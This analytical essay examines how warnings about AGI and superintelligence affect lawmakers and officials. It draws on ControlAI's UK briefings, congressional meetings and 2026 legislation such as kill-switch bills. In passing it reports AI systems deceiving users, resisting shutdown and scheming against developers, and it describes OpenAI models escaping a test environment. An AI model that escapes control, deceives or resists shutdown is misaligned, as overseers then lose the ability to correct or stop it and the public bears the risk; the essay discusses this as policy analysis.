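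A civil servant who receives a briefing that warns about AGI probably already has an opinion of the term and of those who use it, unlike the people who saw only a name in Langer's first experiment. This could weaken or strengthen the word's effect. Langer and colleagues considered the same question about computer scientists, who might react less because they know some of the names are interchangeable, or more because they notice the differences.

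Wording can also make an expert refuse to engage. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' survey of researchers and declined to answer them. He objected that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. An average of the completed answers leaves out people who decline for this reason. A test of a briefing's wording therefore has to count civil servants who discard it after the first paragraph.

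People in online experiments answer privately and never have to defend their answers. A civil servant writing a memo for a minister may find "AGI" clear and still delete it, because a superior or a journalist might laugh at it. In that case the word would affect what officials write without changing what they believe, and a survey of private opinions would not detect this effect.

In most of these experiments, people see a message once and answer questions immediately, but an official may hear about AGI from companies and campaigners every month. Repetition could make the term seem normal, as it did for "artificial intelligence", or make the warnings easier to ignore. To find out, researchers would have to question the same officials again months later.

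Concern does not always determine action. A worried official may have no budget or legal power to act, and a legislator may vote for a strict law without being worried, because voters demand it. Tests on the public can therefore matter to campaigners even if officials react differently. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize voters because politicians respond to public pressure.

### Testing "AGI" on officials

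Researchers can run experiments on legislators. In a study published in 2023, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed American state legislators about AI policy, although they didn't test the term "AGI".

Researchers could test the term with three versions of a two-page briefing. All three would describe the same human-level AI, present the same evidence that people might lose control of it, and propose the same safety rule. One would call the AI "AGI", another "advanced AI", and the third would give it no name. The researchers would send the versions at random to legislative staff and civil servants, ideally through a research service that both parties trust, so that officials' opinions of a campaign group didn't affect the results.

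The main measure would be whether officials take an action, such as asking for a follow-up meeting. Researchers would also ask officials when they think such AI might arrive, how dangerous they think it would be, and whether they would use the briefing's term in a memo. Half of the officials would answer anonymously, and the other half would know that colleagues would see their names and answers.

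Such a test would need many participants. If 20% of officials asked for a meeting after one version and 30% after another, researchers would need about 300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Three versions would need about 900 people. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, so legislative staff and state officials would have to take part. Testing whether the word mattered more when colleagues could see the answers would take several times as many people.

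If "AGI" put off only the officials whose colleagues would see their answers, they would probably be worried about their reputations. If it also lowered the estimates of danger that officials gave privately, the word itself would be reducing their concern.

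## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

No experiment has shown how officials react to the word "AGI", but some campaigners have spent years watching how lawmakers and their staff react to warnings about AI. They describe their methods in detail, partly because they want others to copy them. Their reports may be biased, because they chose whom to approach, kept the records themselves and wanted the meetings to succeed.

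### Washington in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Akash was then working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety and had little experience with government. Many of the meetings came from a mass email to staff who dealt with technology. Most of the AI policy specialists Akash consulted beforehand had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent figure asked Akash not to go.

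Most people had no firm opinion on extinction, which Akash had expected them to dismiss as science fiction. Some could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and others admitted to worrying about something like Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But a typical staff member had little time, with about 100 other priorities, and was glad of the chance to ask what a large language model was.

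Staff members who worried about extinction seldom worked on it. Many staff members were pleased that somebody was thinking about extinction but did not intend to do so themselves, and did not expect their member of Congress to. In about 10% of offices, the member was interested enough to consider introducing a bill or helping to shape someone else's. Akash counted about four people, or roughly one for every 15 meetings, who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. Three worked for Democrats and one for a Republican.

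Staff often asked to see a draft bill, but Akash had only ideas for a licensing system, which were going into a 20-plus-page response to a government consultation. Akash concluded that a short bill and a one-page summary would have been more useful.

These meetings suggest that some officials stay silent about AGI risk because they have 100 other priorities, not because they object to the vocabulary or find the warning unreasonable. That evidence is limited, since people who thought the subject absurd could have left Akash's email unanswered, and Akash acknowledged that staff are expected to be kind to visitors. What staff did afterwards is better evidence than what they said. A minority introduced Akash to colleagues or shared bills they were drafting, and two members of Congress met Akash as a result.

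Akash also gave a fairly mild warning in the meetings, mentioning superintelligence and loss of control among other dangers and rarely making them the main point. Looking back, Akash would have emphasized them more.

### One sentence about extinction

While Akash was in Washington, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that Akash had helped draft. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

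The sentence doesn't mention AGI. It also doesn't give a date, describe how AI might kill everyone or propose a law, so people who disagreed about all three could still sign it. Akash had doubted that it would achieve much, because an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had appeared only weeks earlier. But it gave campaigners something to show people. Akash began citing it in meetings as soon as it was out, and later judged that helping to write it had been more than 100 times as valuable as much of Akash's other work.

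### How ControlAI briefs a British lawmaker

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, built its British campaign around the 2023 statement. It had no inside contacts when it began approaching members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures in late 2024. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how she and her colleagues run a 45-minute meeting.

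People who brief lawmakers assume they know very little about AI. Between 80% and 85% of the lawmakers one briefer met were only somewhat familiar with it, and mostly used chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Several lawmakers said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

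García Martínez starts with the statement and leaves the argument until later. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to defend an outlandish claim on her own authority. Instead, she reports what the scientists and company heads have said, hands over the list of names and lets the lawmaker read it. Some lawmakers are surprised or uncomfortable. She tells them she felt the same and wondered what worried the people who build the technology, which gives her a reason to explain how it works.

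The list shows that serious people are worried, but not that they are right, and a lawmaker who sees only those names won't learn how divided AI researchers are. Lawmakers sometimes object that technology executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't address the suspicion that people in the AI safety community get their estimates from one another.

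García Martínez lists "AGI" among the buzzwords likely to confuse people, along with "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and also recommends explaining the idea behind each in plain language. She explains, for example, that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from data, and even its developers can't fully explain the result. In her experience, lawmakers were very surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so.

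She objects to the word only because her audience doesn't know it, whereas scientists and lawyers who avoid "AGI" usually know it well and dislike its vagueness or its reputation. She readily uses it with other campaigners, to whom she describes the problem of lawmakers "not feeling the AGI". One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A different word for AGI wouldn't remove that doubt about the forecast. She uses examples of what AI systems have done, such as an experiment in which the research group Apollo found that models would scheme against their developers.

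García Martínez then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies have to complete trials, and a regulator has to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She asks why AI should be an exception. This is probably the most useful argument in the briefing, because lawmakers can accept it without believing in extinction, and they already know how to make this kind of rule. Its weakness is that there is no agreed test, comparable to calculating the load on a bridge, to show that people will stay in control of an AI system, so a law could demand proof of safety without anyone knowing what would count as proof.

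She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run. In the poll, 87% of people in Britain wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

A meeting should end with a specific request. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has raised the next steps earlier. PauseAI, a separate group, gives volunteers similar advice for half-hour meetings with congressional staff. Its sample agenda allows ten minutes for a story that covers the problem, a solution, and what lawmakers can do, in that order.

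### "Nobody will add their name"

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a short text. When it showed a draft to several MPs and staff members, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but ControlAI kept the word, and about one in three of the lawmakers it briefed up to May 2025 signed.

The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* may have made it easier for lawmakers to sign. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. In their own voice, signatories say only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. If a sceptical journalist asked an MP about extinction, the MP could point to Hinton. The staff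 were still wrong to say that nobody would sign, but lawmakers were signing a statement that attributes the extinction warning to others, which is easier than making the claim themselves.

ControlAI didn't offer some lawmakers a version without "extinction", so its results can't show whether the word gained or lost signatures. Some lawmakers may have declined for the reason the staff gave.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to lawmakers in person and 14 to staff alone. She says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because those lawmakers felt they were taking a greater risk. The number of signatories then rose steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. This pattern is some evidence that worry about their reputations had been holding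 lawmakers back, since having more signatories lowered the risk of looking foolish without changing the argument for signing. But AI was also improving throughout the period, and García Martínez acknowledges that this progress, together with harms such as sexualized deepfakes, made lawmakers more interested.

Party affiliation made less difference than she had expected. A background in computer science, an interest in problems such as climate change that need international cooperation, or a child working in technology seemed to matter more.

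### What the numbers show

The fullest figures come from an assessment by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. The assessment discloses that some of ControlAI's staff helped found the group and that ControlAI commented on a draft. It reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the three devolved legislatures.

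It also says that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. For 125 people to be 8.9% of the total, there would have to be about 1,404 seats, which is roughly the size of the two houses at Westminster alone. The calculation therefore seems to include the devolved signatories but leave out the 279 seats in their legislatures. Counting both consistently gives lower figures:

| Legislatures | Signatories | Seats | Share |
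|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster | 93 | about 1,404 | 6.6% |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 32 | 279 | 11.5% |
| All | 125 | about 1,683 | 7.4% |

The share of briefed lawmakers who sign is much higher. It rose from one in three in the first report to about 48.5% in the assessment, though the two rates may not be comparable. The later rate excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before the meeting or signed without a meeting, and the first report doesn't mention such exclusions. Some lawmakers may also have needed a year to decide.

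ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if all of them had been first briefings, a signing rate of 48.5% would produce only about 80 signatories, so at least 40 people must have signed without a briefing. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so many of the rest probably came through colleagues or ControlAI's own emails.

The 48.5% signing rate may overstate how many lawmakers would sign if ControlAI could brief them all. ControlAI approached every lawmaker, but García Martínez had briefed only 126 by February, about one in 13. Lawmakers who accept 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are presumably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. There was also no comparison group of lawmakers who received the text without the briefing, so nobody knows how many would have signed anyway. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI,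 says that its staff often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risk and who leave as supporters, which suggests that some briefings did change minds.

The assessment compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest in recent British politics at recruiting lawmakers. ControlAI's lead comes from the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. It recruited MPs, whose votes matter most, at the same rate as Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months and Zero Hour recruited 192 in about five and a half years, which is about 35 a year for each. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in one year.

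ControlAI started with a much less familiar subject than the People's Pledge did. According to the assessment, Ted Lieu was at the time the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum. ControlAI also had only about three people working on the British Parliament, and it has since tried the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

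### From signatures to a bill

A signature costs a lawmaker less than a vote, especially a vote against their own party. The better test is what lawmakers did next.

Several lawmakers raised the subject in Parliament. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Hansard, 2025). In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared that only about five years remained to do so (Hansard, 2026). Hansard shows that three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support.

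Ministers answered in similar language. On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant consequences for the economy and national security (Hansard). The House of Lords Library, which prepares neutral briefings for peers, was more cautious, telling them that experts agreed existing systems couldn't undermine human control, although some of the abilities needed to do so were improving.

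On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment, NC12, to a government cyber security bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. NC12 would let a minister have AI systems or whole data centres switched off in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

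NC12 gives officials something they know how to do. A minister can order a named data centre to switch off without deciding whether the software inside is AGI. This power would also be useful in a cyberattack unrelated to superintelligence, which gives sceptics a reason to support it.

In September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. The bill's text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also provides for monitoring and control powers. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil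 service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

Somewhat fewer people at Westminster backed a ban than had signed the milder statement, though a short deadline could explain most of the drop. The statement asked only for regulation, so campaigners who count all 125 signatories as opponents of superintelligence would be overstating what those lawmakers agreed to.

The government refused to support the bill but left room for narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had mainly briefed backbench MPs and peers, who can't make that decision. Over roughly the same period, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. The briefings therefore reveal much less about ministers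 and civil servants than about legislators. The difference in meetings doesn't prove that the companies changed the decision, since ministers meet businesses for many reasons.

### Blunt warnings and milder openings

ControlAI's results support the view that campaigners should say plainly what they fear. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of that argument in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He observes that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if speakers present it as a serious and widely shared concern. Soares suspects that many people in AI policy mistake their own discomfort with saying such things for evidence that the conversation would go badly.

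The warning that nobody would sign a text about extinction fits his suspicion well. García Martínez adds that candour is also practical, because lawmakers tell each other what they hear, and a campaigner who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour another will soon lose the trust of both.

Another argument for bluntness is that governments tend to address the danger people describe to them. Campaigners who talk only about hacking may get only a test for hacking, like the one in Trump's June 2026 order.

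Soares's argument accounts less well for how listeners respond to a claim they find incredible. If a speaker treats an alarming belief as obvious, someone hearing it for the first time may resent being treated as slow. The speaker can be calm and open about the belief without doing that. García Martínez's method is less blunt than her organization's reputation suggests. She talks about extinction only after presenting a list of famous names, and she advises campaigners to admit how uncertain they are.

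Other campaigners begin with national security. Their best argument is that governments already have agencies, budgets and legal powers to deal with such threats, so officials don't have to take up a strange new subject. Westminster Brief reproduces a question in which a member of the Lords quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A minister can't easily dismiss a warning from MI5 as science fiction. The UK government's answer to Sobel also suggests that this approach can get further than calling for a ban.

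Talk of national security risks leading to a race. At a congressional meeting in April 2026, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, who now works for the AI Policy Network, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress didn't deal with key security concerns. A lawmaker could take that as a reason to make AI safer or to build it faster. The US-China Commission had already used the rivalry with China to argue for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

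Starting from present harms has a different advantage: it requires no predictions. An MP whose constituent has found a fake pornographic picture of herself online knows that the harm is real and who suffered it. In September 2026, Parliament's joint committee on human rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight, because existing law couldn't manage the technology's risks (The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026)). Focus groups in the United States also responded well when speakers began with current problems and left catastrophe until last. But a law written for deepfakes might give officials no power over a model that escapes from a laboratory. Campaigners still have to explain that later danger, and a 45-minute meeting may end before they reach it.

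Lawmakers don't always keep these approaches separate. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel starts from the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment, calls superintelligence a threat to national security and asks for binding regulation. Journalists also mix the vocabularies. Fortune (2026) wrote in its July coverage of ControlAI's campaign that lawmakers in London were worried about "artificial general intelligence", a term García Martínez deliberately avoids.

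### What moved Congress in 2026

The American debate changed faster in 2026 than after any campaign of briefings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable on AI and American power that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Members began with specific concerns. One feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic fakes, and a third worried that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill.

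Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He asked this in plain words, without using "AGI" or "superintelligence". Many members brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Not everyone was alarmed. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but in the same answer he asked the government to fund AI safety research seriously. One member praised AI in factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen.

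ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, so briefings may have prepared some members for this conversation. However, the article mentions Mythos but no campaign, so the model is a more likely trigger.

Lawmakers reacted faster and more specifically to OpenAI's escaped models. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Officials could order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy. Six House members from both parties also proposed mandatory security audits for the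 most powerful models.

In 2024, Lieu said he couldn't write a law until he knew which harm it should stop. Years of warnings about AGI apparently hadn't given him a specific one, but two years later, because of OpenAI's disclosure, he was able to describe one: "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

But some of these lawmakers were ready to act before the incident. Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before their release. Few offices can write a bill from scratch in two days, so the sponsors of the other proposals had probably done some of the work in advance. Scientists and campaigners had also spent years explaining the phrase "loss of control" to officials. Lawmakers may have responded so quickly because they already had this language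 and some draft proposals.

A warning had a similar effect in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that his resignation was the main motive for talks on a bipartisan safety bill between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. The claim comes from people with knowledge of the talks who spoke to Semafor.

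Coxon used the words that cautious advisers tell campaigners to avoid, and senior senators responded. But unlike a typical campaigner, he had worked inside a leading company and given up his job. He also spoke less than two months after an AI system had escaped. His case suggests that a messenger's sacrifice and timing can matter more than mild language. But we don't know how the same senators would have responded if he had resigned in 2023, or if he had warned only of "serious security risks".

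Companies were also pressing Congress to act. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and House Democrats began planning a select committee on AI in case they won the chamber in November, which they did. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody can say how much of the change came from the incident, the resignation, the companies or the approaching election.

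The most sweeping proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton and others on AI's "extraordinary dangers". On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

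Sanders also wanted the subject raised in the election campaign, telling Semafor that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Three years earlier, Akash had hesitated to dwell on superintelligence in private meetings with junior staff.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Britain's government was likewise willing to discuss the danger but not to ban its source. After the July incident, the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask for an update (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). On 30 November, less than three months after his government had rejected Sobel's ban, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it (PoliticsHome's *Andy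 Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026)).

Lawmakers who put "superintelligence" into a bill also face the old argument about definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would prohibit. If that is right, the bill could classify products that companies now sell legally as superintelligence and ban them.
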